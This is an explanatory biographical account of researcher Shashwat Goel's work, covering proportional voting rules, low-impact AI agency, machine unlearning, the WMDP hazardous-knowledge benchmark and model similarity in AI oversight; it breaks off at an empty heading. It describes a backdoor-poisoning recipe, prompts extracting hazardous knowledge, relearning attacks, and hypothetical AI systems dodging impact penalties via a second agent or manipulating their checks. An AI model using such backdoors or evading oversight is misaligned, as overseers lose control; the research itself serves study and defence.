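# Shashwat Goel: a research career from IIIT Hyderabad to Tübingen

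## Education, internships and first papers, 2019–2023

Shashwat Goel is a machine learning researcher who studied in Hyderabad, India, and began a doctorate in Tübingen, Germany, in 2024. AIhub's biographical page, *Shashwat Goel*, lists his interests as the science of data and evaluations in machine learning and how AI can iteratively improve. Most of his papers concern language models, which are neural networks that learn from text and produce text in reply to a prompt. Many deal with benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. Some later papers use reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

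The early record is more mixed than that, and its best-known paper is about voting.

### Hyderabad and the internships

Goel's CV, last updated in July 2024, lists a joint B.Tech. and M.S. by Research in computer science at the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) Hyderabad from 2019 to 2024 (Goel, 2024). His adviser was Ponnurangam Kumaraguru, whose research group is called Precog. Precog's *Publications* covers fake news, online protest, Indian legal data and text that mixes Hindi with English. Goel's thesis was on machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove the influence of chosen data.

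*Probing Negation in Language Models*, one of the group's smaller papers, reflects Goel's interest by 2023 in how language models represent meaning. Singh, Goel and colleagues found that a simple classifier applied to the internal representations of models such as RoBERTa could tell whether a sentence contained "not" about 98% of the time. But a classifier that had learned to separate true from false statements fell from 78% accuracy to 26% once the statements were negated. The models therefore encoded the word, but it did not change how they represented the truth of a statement.

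From April to August 2020, Goel worked on Apertium, an open-source machine translation project, through Google Summer of Code. He and his mentors, Mikel Forcada and Jorge Gracia, later published a method for generating bilingual dictionaries by exploring graphs of existing ones. He already had some background in linguistics, having received an honourable mention at the International Olympiad of Linguistics before university. In 2021 he interned at EPFL's Distributed Computing Laboratory in Switzerland in May and June, then worked on language evolution at the Santa Fe Institute from July to September. In the summer of 2022 he worked on social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, under Jérôme Lang and Dominik Peters at LAMSADE, a laboratory in Paris. A year later he was a quantitative research intern at Millennium India, where he worked on automating the choice of models for finding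 trading signals.

The Paris summer influenced Goel the most. Peters co-wrote the voting paper, and its acknowledgements credit Lang with proposing key ideas. The other co-author was Nikhil Chandak, a fellow student at IIIT Hyderabad with whom Goel had already won a government hackathon on allocating COVID-19 swabs to laboratories.

### Fair shares over many votes

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) addresses a familiar complaint about majority rule when a group makes a series of decisions. In each round, every voter marks the options they approve, and the usual procedure picks the option with the most approvals. If a fixed 51% of the voters always want the same thing, they get every decision, and the other 49% get what they want only by coincidence.

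Majority rule may be the best way to make a single decision, but there is a better way to make a series of them, because different groups can win different rounds. Suppose five people face ten yes-or-no decisions, and three always want yes while two always want no. Majority rule produces ten yeses, whereas a proportional rule should produce about six yeses and four noes.

This is hard to state when the blocs are not fixed, since the options may change every round and people who agree on Monday may disagree on Tuesday. The paper therefore defines no groups in advance. It counts a set of voters as agreeing in a round if they all approve at least one common option, and its guarantees cover every such set at once. The basic guarantee, Weak PJR (for Proportional Justified Representation), applies to groups that agree in every round. With n voters and T rounds, if such a group has at least ℓ·n/T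 members, then in at least ℓ rounds some member must approve the decision. In the example, the two no-voters meet the threshold for ℓ = 4, since 4·5/10 is 2, and the three yes-voters meet it for ℓ = 6. Any rule that satisfies Weak PJR must therefore split the ten decisions six to four.

PJR proper extends the guarantee to groups that agree in only k of the rounds, but raises the required group size to ℓ·n/k. A group of 40% of the voters that agrees in half the rounds is entitled to roughly 20% of the decisions.

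There is a catch in the phrase "some member". A group can collect its ℓ rounds while each individual in it is happy with far fewer. The paper gives a case with eight rounds in which two voters always share one favourite and are owed four decisions. A sequence can satisfy PJR by choosing twice an option that only the first of them likes and twice an option that only the second likes, which leaves each with two. EJR (Extended Justified Representation) closes part of this gap by requiring that at least one single member approve ℓ decisions. It also comes in a weak form, for groups that agree in every round. One satisfied member may still look like a thin guarantee, but AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024), a plain-language account of the work, points to earlier results that no rule can always promise the full share to all members. (That account,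 like the conference version, uses older names: its "Strong EJR" is now EJR, and its "EJR" is now Weak EJR.)

The paper then adapts three rules from the theory of electing committees, two of them with roots in the 1890s.

Sequential Phragmén decides each round as it comes. Each decision places a total load of 1 on the voters who approve it, split equally, and the rule picks the option that keeps the highest resulting load as low as possible. In the five-person example, yes wins the first round because it would leave its three backers with a load of 1/3 each, while no would leave its two backers with 1/2 each. No wins the second round because another yes would raise its backers' loads to 2/3, while no would still leave its backers with 1/2. Yes wins the third round, and the fourth is a tie at a load of 1. However the tie is broken, yes has won three times and no twice after five rounds. Everyone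 then carries the same load, and the pattern repeats.

The Method of Equal Shares gives each voter a budget of 1 and charges n/T, here 1/2, for every decision. It picks the option whose supporters can cover the price with the smallest individual payment. Yes-voters pay 1/6 each and no-voters would pay 1/4, so yes wins the first six rounds. By then the yes-voters have spent their budgets, and no wins the last four. The total is the same as before, though the minority might feel poorly represented during the first six rounds.

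Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) requires all the rounds to be known in advance. A voter who approves U of the decisions contributes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/U to a score, and the rule maximises the total. Each additional approval therefore adds less than the one before. Going from six yeses to seven would add 3/7 to the score and remove 2/4, so the rule stops at six.

| Rule | What it must know in advance | Weak PJR | PJR | Weak EJR | EJR |
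|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential Phragmén | Nothing about later rounds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Method of Equal Shares | The number of rounds | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Proportional Approval Voting | All votes in all rounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first row was somewhat surprising, because earlier researchers had conjectured that no fast algorithm could achieve even Weak PJR, and Sequential Phragmén is fast. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a group S is owed ℓ decisions but gets fewer. Its members then carry a combined load of at most ℓ − 1, so whenever they agree on an option, the rule could choose it at a load of no more than ℓ/|S| per person. Any option that beats theirs must therefore keep its own backers at or below that load. Under this limit, the voters outside S can carry at most k − ℓ units in total. But at least k − ℓ + 1 of the k rounds went against S, and each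 added a full unit to those voters' load, which is a contradiction.

The Method of Equal Shares can fail when a minority agrees only early on. In one instance with eight voters and sixteen rounds, three voters share a favourite for the first ten rounds and then scatter. The other five always agree, and they buy all ten early rounds because splitting the price five ways makes each round cheaper per voter. The three then have no shared favourites left, and each ends up with two decisions they support, but EJR requires that at least one of them get three. PAV avoids this by taking later rounds into account. Computing its best sequence is NP-hard, so the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the problem, but the paper shows that a faster version, which improves the sequence one swap at a time, keeps all four guarantees.

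There is little room to strengthen these results. If the group-size threshold in PJR is lowered at all, some instances have no sequence that satisfies it. Other researchers have since proved that no rule can satisfy EJR without seeing future votes. It is still unknown whether a rule that decides round by round can satisfy Weak EJR, and a positive answer would settle a major problem in the theory of committee elections.

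### What the data showed

The experiments compare these rules with two earlier proportional rules and with ordinary approval voting, in which the most popular option wins each round. The reported measures are the average share of decisions that voters approve, that share for the voter at the 25th percentile, and the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well.

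The journal version, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2026), reports 1,000 simulated trials in which voters were split into two clusters, one twice the size of the other. With 20 voters and 50 rounds, approval voting satisfied the average voter in 49% of decisions and PAV in 44%. PAV did much better for the minority, raising satisfaction at the 25th percentile from 1% to 25%. It also cut the Gini coefficient from 0.41 to 0.20.

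The second test used anonymised ballots from 15 counties in California and Colorado, where people vote on dozens of offices and ballot measures at once. The official method, which amounts to approval voting, was again the most unequal. PAV was more equal and barely lowered the average. This is the paper's most appealing result, but it also needs the most caution, because the model counts every decision as equally important. A minority that wins the race for coroner but loses the one for sheriff is treated as getting its way half the time. Chandak and colleagues suggest weighting issues as an extension and say the election results need much more analysis. They also note that no proportional rule in this setting can be immune to strategic voting. A voter who expects a popular option to win anyway may do better by not approving it and saving influence for later.

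The third experiment, the closest to AI, uses the Moral Machine, a public dataset of several million judgements about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Individual respondents gave only about 13 answers each, too few to model, so the team trained one preference model for each of 197 countries and used these models as voters. For comparison, they trained a combined model on 100 answers from each country. Despite this balanced training data, the combined model did not blend the countries' views even roughly in proportion. It made the same choice as approval voting in 84% of rounds, while all five proportional rules spread satisfaction much more evenly.

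So pooling everyone's preferences into one model can amount to majority rule, even when nobody chose it. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The team generated dilemmas on which countries disagree strongly, because random ones produced nearly identical preferences everywhere. It also measured "satisfaction" by the approval of a country's model, without checking it against actual people. The team calls the experiment small and warns against using it to justify automated moral decisions.

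The work won one of three outstanding paper awards at the 2024 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #AAAI2024 outstanding paper winners* (2024). The conference received more than 12,000 submissions, according to Goel's CV. In *Proportional Representation for AI*, Peters has since used the model as a starting point for mixing the outputs of several AI systems and for training preference models on labels from people who disagree.

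### Early work on AI safety

While the voting paper was taking shape, Goel also wrote with Danilo Naiff about a more speculative problem. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews the idea that a powerful AI system might be made safe by penalising it for changing the world too much. This approach is attractive because nobody would have to teach the system everything people value; it would only have to do its job and leave the rest alone. Naiff and Goel illustrate the goal with a puzzle from the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI must put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and do nothing else.

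"Nothing else" is hard to define. Impact is a difference from some default, and each candidate default causes problems. If the default is the world as it was when the system was switched on, the system has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If it is the world in which the system never acted, the system has a reason to undo its own past effects, even helpful ones that people now rely on. If it is the world in which the system stops acting from now on, the default for a self-driving car halfway round a bend is a crash.

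Measuring the difference is no easier. Every action rearranges countless atoms, and a crude physical measure could count a slight shift in the planets' orbits as a larger impact than the death of everyone on Earth. More refined proposals penalise a system for changing its ability to reach various goals or states, but the system can evade some of these penalties by building a second agent to which they do not apply. Naiff and Goel raise another problem, which they think the literature has neglected. The system measures impact using its own model of the world, so it may have an incentive to distort that model, and a concept of impact that was sound may stop being so as the model improves.

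Naiff and Goel argue that impact should still be easier to learn than values. Erring on the side of caution makes a system less useful but not less safe, and people who disagree about what is good may agree about what is impactful. In their example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland impactful. They suggest counting an action as impactful if it is so for any human. This is an odd fit with the voting paper, because it gives every person something like a veto, and with enough people, that might leave the system unable to do anything. They accept that caution will reduce capability, and that setting the size of the penalty is an open problem even if the measure is right. They propose training a model on human ratings of impact, but warn that it might learn to manipulate the check. The paper has no experiments and settles little, but it usefully shows how the simple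 version of the idea fails.

In spring 2023 Goel facilitated AI Safety Fundamentals, a course run by BlueDot Impact, and in spring 2024 he was head teaching assistant for Responsible and Safe AI at IIIT Hyderabad. He had earlier been a teaching assistant for automata theory and graph neural networks. He founded the university's machine learning reading group and its effective altruism group, part of a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited resources. He also headed the theory group and the programming club. The talks on his CV include "Population Ethics" and "Making Calibrated Predictions". His work as a safety researcher began in July 2023, when he joined MATS, a research training programme in AI safety.

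## Machine unlearning and AI safety research, 2022–2024

As a student, Goel worked longest on machine unlearning. Deleting a person's record from a database is simple, but a neural network trained on that record may have memorised parts of it, and nobody can locate where they are stored. Privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR are based on the idea that people may withdraw their data, so a company may have to remove it from its trained models too. A second motive for unlearning is bad training data. Wrong labels or malicious examples can change how a model treats new inputs, and developers may find out only after training.

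Researchers usually judge unlearning against a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data, since that model cannot have learned anything specific to it. Retraining takes a lot of compute, so they look for "inexact" methods, which adjust the existing model and try to remove the data's influence. Formally, a method succeeds if the distribution of models it produces cannot be told apart from one that some training procedure produces using only the remaining data. Comparing whole distributions of networks is impractical, so researchers rely on partial tests. Goel's first paper on the subject argued that these tests were too easy to pass.

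### A harder test

*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (2022) begins with the common practice of comparing an unlearned model to a single retrained one. Goel and Ameya Prabhu of the University of Oxford were joint first authors, and their co-authors were Amartya Sanyal, Ser-Nam Lim, Philip Torr and Kumaraguru.

Comparing a model with the retrained one can wrongly fail it or wrongly pass it. A network with random weights holds no trace of the deleted data, but it fails because it doesn't resemble the retrained model. The team also proved that two simple networks can have arbitrarily close weights and nearly equal test error but differ greatly in fairness and in robustness to adversarial inputs. If the deleted data had damaged either property, a similarity check could miss the damage and pass the model.

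Their alternative is to plant a fault that is easy to measure. In the Interclass Confusion test, the evaluator picks two similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and swaps the labels on some training images of each. After training a model on this data, the evaluator uses the unlearning method to delete exactly the mislabelled images, then counts how often the model still mistakes one class for the other. The remaining labels are correct, so any confusion beyond that of a model retrained without the deleted images must come from those images. Errors on the deleted images show memorisation and, more seriously, errors on new images of cats and dogs show that the model has learned a false distinction that it applies generally.

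The test also shows a limit of methods that only remove information. Suppose a model has only two classes to learn and half the labels in each are wrong. The labels then carry no information, so the model will do little better than chance on new images. If the images with wrong labels are deleted, a new model could learn the task from the rest. Removing information from the original model can't make it match the new one, because the original never learned the task, so good unlearning may also need some learning.

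Goel and Prabhu's team proposed two simple baselines. EU-k freezes all but the last k layers of the network and retrains those k layers from scratch on the remaining data. CF-k continues training those layers without resetting them, relying on neural networks' tendency to forget data they are no longer trained on.

In one trial, each method had to make a model forget one class from a five-class image set. The original model assigned 98% of the deleted images to that class. EU-10 cut this to 2%, and CF-10 cut it to 15.6% in about half the time. A published method based on Fisher information, which estimates how much each weight matters, left the figure near 95% and took more than ten times as long as retraining. Two other methods cut it to about 20%, but their test errors rose to 74% and 80%, about as bad as random guessing, which gives 80% with five classes. The time savings in this trial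 were small, since full retraining took only 12 seconds and EU-10 took 11.

When the team retrained only the last layer of a 110-layer network, the usual test of deleting a whole class detected nothing left to remove. The Interclass Confusion test showed that the model still confused the two classes on new images. Methods that change only the last layer therefore leave much of the damage in the earlier layers. The team also found that standard safeguards against overfitting, such as stopping training early, made later unlearning easier.

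A method that claims to handle any deletion must pass the test, but passing does not prove that the method works, and nobody knows what score should count as a pass. Precog reported in March 2023 that a Google Brain paper, *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, had cited the work. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* introduces a method called SCRUB and treats repairing confusion from mislabelled data as an application separate from privacy, with its own requirements.

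### When only some of the bad data is known

All of this assumes that someone can list the data to delete. That is reasonable when users send deletion requests, but much less so when a developer discovers that someone has tampered with a training set scraped from millions of web pages. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this second case, where the developer may be unable to identify all the affected data.

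Let S be the training set, M the manipulated samples in it, and F the part of M that the developer has identified. The fraction identified is α = |F|/|M|. Let D be the affected domain, meaning the kinds of input on which the manipulation causes errors. An unlearning method receives the trained model, S and F, and returns a new model, which has two goals:

- **Corrected accuracy:** the probability of giving the true label to a new input from D, which should rise.
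- **Retained accuracy:** the same probability for a new input outside D, which should not fall.

A good method reaches high corrected accuracy at a small α. The target is what retraining would achieve if the developer could remove all of M. The method has no information about the type of manipulation, but the paper assumes that F is a random sample of M, as it would be if the developer had carefully checked a random portion of the data.

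Retraining can fail under these conditions, for example after a backdoor attack. An attacker takes 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, turns a few pixels in the bottom-right corner of each image white, and changes the label to class zero. The model learns to associate the white patch with class zero. If the developer finds and deletes 400 of the 500 images and retrains from scratch, the new model learns the backdoor again, because the other 100 still have the patch and the false label, and no clean image shows the patch with a different label.

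In the experiments, retraining did not improve performance on poisoned inputs until the developer had found at least 80% of the poisoned data. The trends were similar when the team manipulated only 0.2% of the training data, or 100 images in CIFAR-10.

A faster approximation of retraining would therefore still produce the wrong result. In privacy work, the ideal result is known and the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Corrective unlearning adds a statistical difficulty, since the method must infer from F what else is wrong. Goel and colleagues cite results in learning theory suggesting that this may be impossible when the known examples are few and the manipulation is subtle. Corrective unlearning should also improve the model by removing the influence of bad data, whereas deleting good private data usually makes a model slightly worse.

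The team tested this backdoor and cat–dog style label confusion on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They manipulated 1% of the training data, or 10% for confusion on CIFAR-10, and varied α from 0.1 to 1. The table gives the average running times and the side effects on CIFAR-10, measured as changes in retained accuracy averaged over α.

| Method | What it does | Poisoning (points) | Confusion (points) | Minutes |
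|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Starts again without F | +0.75 | +0.44 | 49.9 |
| Catastrophic forgetting | Continues training without F | +0.97 | +0.79 | 10.5 |
| Bad Teacher | Pushes outputs on F towards those of a random network | +0.29 | +0.23 | 33.2 |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the old outputs on F, then restores the rest | +0.69 | −3.27 | 16.9 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) | Shrinks weights that matter unusually much for F | −8.94 | −1.63 | 1.8 |

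No method handled both manipulations well when 80% or less of the bad data was identified. Surprisingly, SSD removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned data known, which shows that the problem is not hopeless. However, it lowered accuracy elsewhere by nearly nine points and had no effect on label confusion.

The team argues that a backdoor depends on a few weights that link the patch to the false label. Some weights in the poisoned model were about 800 times as important for the identified data as for the rest, while in the confused model no ratio reached 200. The confused model therefore had no small set of responsible weights for SSD to shrink. Retraining showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily on confusion as α rose. A likely reason is that the correctly labelled cats and dogs counteract the mislabelled ones, so every deletion helps, whereas nothing counteracts the poison.

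Another poisoning test used PCam, a set of lymph-node scans labelled by whether they show cancer that has spread. SSD again worked when only a small part of the poisoned data was known, and this time SCRUB did too. With only two classes, a model pushed away from the wrong label moves towards the right one, so this success is weak evidence about harder tasks.

The practical obstacles are larger than the averages suggest. SSD's results depend heavily on its settings, and a developer without the correct labels cannot choose those settings by measuring corrected accuracy. The team chose settings by giving equal weight to ordinary validation accuracy and the share of identified samples whose predicted class changed. They did not test attackers who adapt to the unlearning method, or cases where the developer mistakenly flags clean data. The paper is valuable for showing that the field's gold standard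 does not fit this problem, though it offers no new method.

Goel's *Curriculum Vitae* lists the work at a 2024 ICLR workshop on data-centric machine learning, with a recommendation for journal publication. Goel and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2024. Others have since adopted the setting. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) includes a corrective case and repeats that a naively retrained model is not the gold standard in that case.

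### The extension to graphs

A graph neural network learns from connected items, such as papers that cite one another. Each item passes information to its neighbours, so bad data spreads. In *A Cognac Shot To Forget Bad Memories*, Kolipaka, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that existing graph unlearning methods failed even when given all of the manipulated data. Goel and Arvindh Arun advised the project equally, and the paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025.

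Their method, Cognac, alternates two steps. The first inverts the features of the known bad items to find the neighbours whose predictions change most, then pushes those neighbours' internal representations away from the bad items and towards their other neighbours. The second unlearns the old labels of the known bad items while continuing to train on everything else. Cognac recovered most of the lost accuracy when only 5% of the manipulated data had been identified, often beat retraining, and was about eight times as efficient.

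In one comparison on a co-authorship network, the method raised accuracy on the affected classes from 44% to 79%, while a model trained on fully correct data reached 90%. However, accuracy on the other classes fell from 90% to 82%. The method also assumes that connected items tend to be alike, which is not true of every graph.

### MATS and the Center for AI Safety

Goel stayed in MATS (at the time the Stanford Existential Risk Institute's ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme) until December 2023, spending part of that time in Berkeley. His mentor was Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. A grant through the programme also funded his work on corrective unlearning. During this period he worked with much larger teams on two papers about what language models represent internally, a question he had already approached through his work on negation.

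The first was *Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues. They looked for concepts such as honesty or risk in patterns of activity across many neurons at once, whereas most earlier attempts to explain neural networks in detail had worked upwards from individual neurons and the connections between them.

The approach has two parts, called "reading" and "control". In reading, a researcher gives the model texts that vary in a concept such as honesty, records the model's internal activity and fits a direction that tracks the difference. In control, the researcher changes the activity along such a direction and checks whether the model's behaviour also changes. This check matters because a direction that correlates with honesty might have no effect on whether the model is honest. The main numerical result was a gain of 18.1 percentage points over the standard score on TruthfulQA,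 a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. The method needed no labelled examples.

The paper also covers emotion, bias, power-seeking, memorisation and more, so it is better read as a case for a research programme than as a full treatment of any of these topics. It succeeded in making that case, and by 2025 the subject had its own survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, which keeps the division into reading and control. Goel was one of the original paper's 21 authors, listed under the Center for AI Safety.

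The second paper combined this idea with unlearning. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still has the knowledge, and a clever prompt may extract it. Removing the knowledge should prevent this.

Their Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy is a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions (3,668 in a later release) that cost more than $200,000 to develop. To avoid publishing dangerous information, experts wrote questions on neighbouring or preliminary knowledge and removed anything sensitive. The team tested the proxy against 122 sensitive biology questions that it kept private. Models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the proxy seems reasonable at least for biology.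 A low score suggests that a model lacks useful knowledge, but a model with a high score could not necessarily guide someone through building a weapon.

The accompanying method, CUT, computes how a model's internal activity differs when it is prompted as a novice in a dangerous subject and when it is prompted as an expert. It then trains the model to shift its activity in the novice direction on hazardous text, while a second term in the training objective keeps activity on ordinary text close to the original. This is control in the sense of the earlier paper, except that CUT changes the model's weights.

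CUT lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. Guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. SCRUB and SSD, which Goel had tested on images, did much worse. SCRUB left biology accuracy at 45.2%, and SSD reduced MMLU accuracy to 41.5%. The team did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would justify the loss of general ability. CUT was not very precise either, and sharply reduced scores in introductory virology and computer security.

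Goel was one of four "third co-authors" among more than 50 authors, and the acknowledgements credit MATS with supporting him. Li and colleagues cite the corrective unlearning paper's finding that existing methods struggle without all the relevant training data, and say that CUT overcomes this. CUT does work from samples of a subject rather than a complete list, but it is designed to suppress the subject, whereas corrective unlearning must restore right answers, a different and arguably harder task. ICML accepted Li and colleagues' paper in 2024.

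### How long unlearning lasts

Li and colleagues had some evidence that the knowledge was gone. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity recovered little of it. An automated attack that broke the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps still produced gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500, but the attack used only one question from each of two subjects. The team acknowledged that CUT does not stop people from recovering the knowledge by retraining an open model.

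That weakness has turned out to be serious. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes tests of RMU, which replaced CUT in later releases of the WMDP project. In those tests, further training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities. The survey reports the conclusion that existing methods mostly hide knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), routine training on a harmless task can also undo the unlearning accidentally. *SoK* (2026) also found shallow forgetting that modest changes to a model's weights could reverse.

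Intervening during training seems to have a more lasting effect than unlearning afterward. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model treated with RMU regained its lost knowledge within 50 steps of further training. A model originally trained to confine the knowledge to removable parts took 350 steps, the same as one trained on strictly filtered data. Unlearning after training may still be useful for a model that outsiders can query but not retrain, but it offers little protection if anyone can download the weights. The benchmark has remained in use longer than the original method, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* used it in November 2026 to compare newer methods.

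### The thesis

IIIT Hyderabad's summary of Goel's thesis, *New Frontiers for Machine Unlearning*, begins with manipulated and incorrect data in large internet datasets before discussing privacy, the traditional reason for unlearning. The 2022 paper began with personal data and presented unlearning corrupted data as an additional use.

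## Model similarity and evaluation in Tübingen, 2024–2025

Goel began his PhD in 2024 at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists two advisers, Jonas Geiping and Douwe Kiela. Kiela was chief executive of Contextual AI, according to AIhub. Geiping leads Safety- and Efficiency-Aligned Learning, a joint group of the two institutes that began in October 2023. The Max Planck Institute's *Research Overview* describes work on auditing large models, for example for prompts that break their safety training or for text they have memorised. Geiping's ELLIS Institute page also mentions data poisoning, which Goel had studied in his work on unlearning.

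During this period, Goel's main subject changed from repairing models to evaluating them, but he kept many of the same collaborators. Ameya Prabhu, his co-author on the unlearning papers, was also in Tübingen by then, and Kumaraguru and Chandak each co-wrote papers with Goel.

### Measuring how alike two models are

As language models improve, people need more time and expertise to check their work. Developers therefore use one model to grade another's answers, known as LLM-as-a-judge, or to label another's training data. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues call both practices AI oversight and ask what happens when the two models make the same mistakes. Goel conceived the project, proposed its measure of similarity and led the training experiments. Joschka Strüber led the experiments on judges, Ilze Amanda Auzina the statistics,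 and Karuna Chandra the analysis of trends. The team presented the work as a spotlight poster at ICML in July 2025 and released a software package for measuring similarity.

Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity between accurate models. If two models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions, so they will look similar however they answer the rest. An older measure called error consistency subtracts the overlap expected by chance, but it only considers whether each answer is right, so two models that are always wrong count as identical even if they never give the same wrong answer.

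Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA) compares the answers themselves:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the models would choose the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For one question, this means multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the results. CAPA then averages over all questions. Chance agreement is

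p̄₁ × p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁) × (1 − p̄₂) × the average of 1/(number of options − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option. The first term covers cases where both are right. The second covers cases where both choose the same wrong option, assuming that each spreads its mistakes evenly.

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and always give one answer with certainty, they would agree by chance on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653, of the questions. If they actually agree on 0.74, CAPA is (0.74 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.25. A score of 0 means the models agree only as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and the maximum is 1.

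If these two models are both right on 70% of the questions and both wrong on 10%, their error consistency is 0.375 regardless of which wrong answers they give. Their CAPA is 0.13 if their wrong answers never match and 0.42 if they always do.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, two identical models that are split 50–50 on every two-option question get a score of 0. Answers drawn from them would match only half the time. CAPA is therefore better at detecting shared confident mistakes than shared uncertainty.

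### Judges and teachers

Some leaderboards leave the judge model out of the ranking because models tend to favour their own answers. Excluding the judge is not enough if judges also favour models that resemble them. To test whether they do, the team took 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, choosing ones that could also be answered without the options. Thirty-nine models answered each question with and without the options. The team used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and similarity, and nine judge models marked the free-form answers right or wrong without an answer key.

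Qwen2.5-72B, for example, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple choice (51%, against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B). Across the judges, the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since accurate models tend to resemble good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge.

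Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after recruiters' preference for candidates like themselves. Shared errors can produce it without anything like taste, because a judge that gets a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had missed.

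Goel's own experiments were on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels comes to outperform the weaker one. Judged by accuracy alone, it seems strange that a teacher that is right 70% of the time can raise a student from 60% to 75%. The original explanation was that the student already has the relevant knowledge and training elicits it. Goel and colleagues suggested that the student also learns things from the teacher that only the teacher had knowledge of.

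They trained three student models with 7–9 billion parameters on labels from four teacher models with 1–3 billion, using 15 language tasks, for 180 runs in total. Students improved more when they were less similar to their teachers at the start, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflects the difference in accuracy between teacher and student. Controlling for that difference weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still significant.

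| Model or ceiling | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on true labels | 86.3% |
| Either the true-label student or the teacher is right | 89.2% |

Researchers had treated the student trained on true labels as the ceiling for elicitation. On questions that this student got right and the teacher got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time, so it must have used its own knowledge. On questions where only the teacher was right, it was right 42.2% of the time. The paper attributes all of this 42.2% to knowledge passed on by the teacher, but some of it may be chance, since two training runs of the same model rarely produce identical mistakes. The paper's new ceiling of 89.2% is also optimistic, because a student could reach it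 only by knowing which source to trust on every question.

### The trend and the risk

The paper's title comes from its third finding. The team used published answers from 130 models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, covering MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. They sorted the models into five accuracy bands and compared each model only with others in its band from different developers, so that a model and its direct descendants would not inflate the result. Average CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. The trend was stronger among models with extra training to follow instructions. A preliminary look at Mamba models, which use a different architecture, suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to avoid the trend.

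Goel and colleagues infer a risk that people will rely more on AI oversight as mistakes become harder to find, just when the overseers become more likely to miss the same mistakes. This is plausible, but the paper does not show an oversight system failing in this way. CAPA can also rise while the number of shared mistakes falls, because better models make fewer mistakes overall. The benefit of having a second model check the first still declines in that case.

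The paper also acknowledges that its results on judges and training are correlations, and that a causal test would require making a model less similar to others without making it less capable. It adds that its multiple-choice results may not carry over to free-form text, or to tasks where checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

The chance baseline is also too simple, since wrong options are rarely equally plausible. If good models all reject the implausible options and choose the same plausible wrong one, CAPA counts this as similarity even though the question may be partly responsible. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a stricter baseline, based on how often other models choose the same wrong answer to each question. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, shared failures still exceeded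 chance. The average excess (maximum 1) was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing had the most structure in common and 0.086 for those with the least. However, their baseline does not fully account for some questions being harder for all models.

### Later evidence

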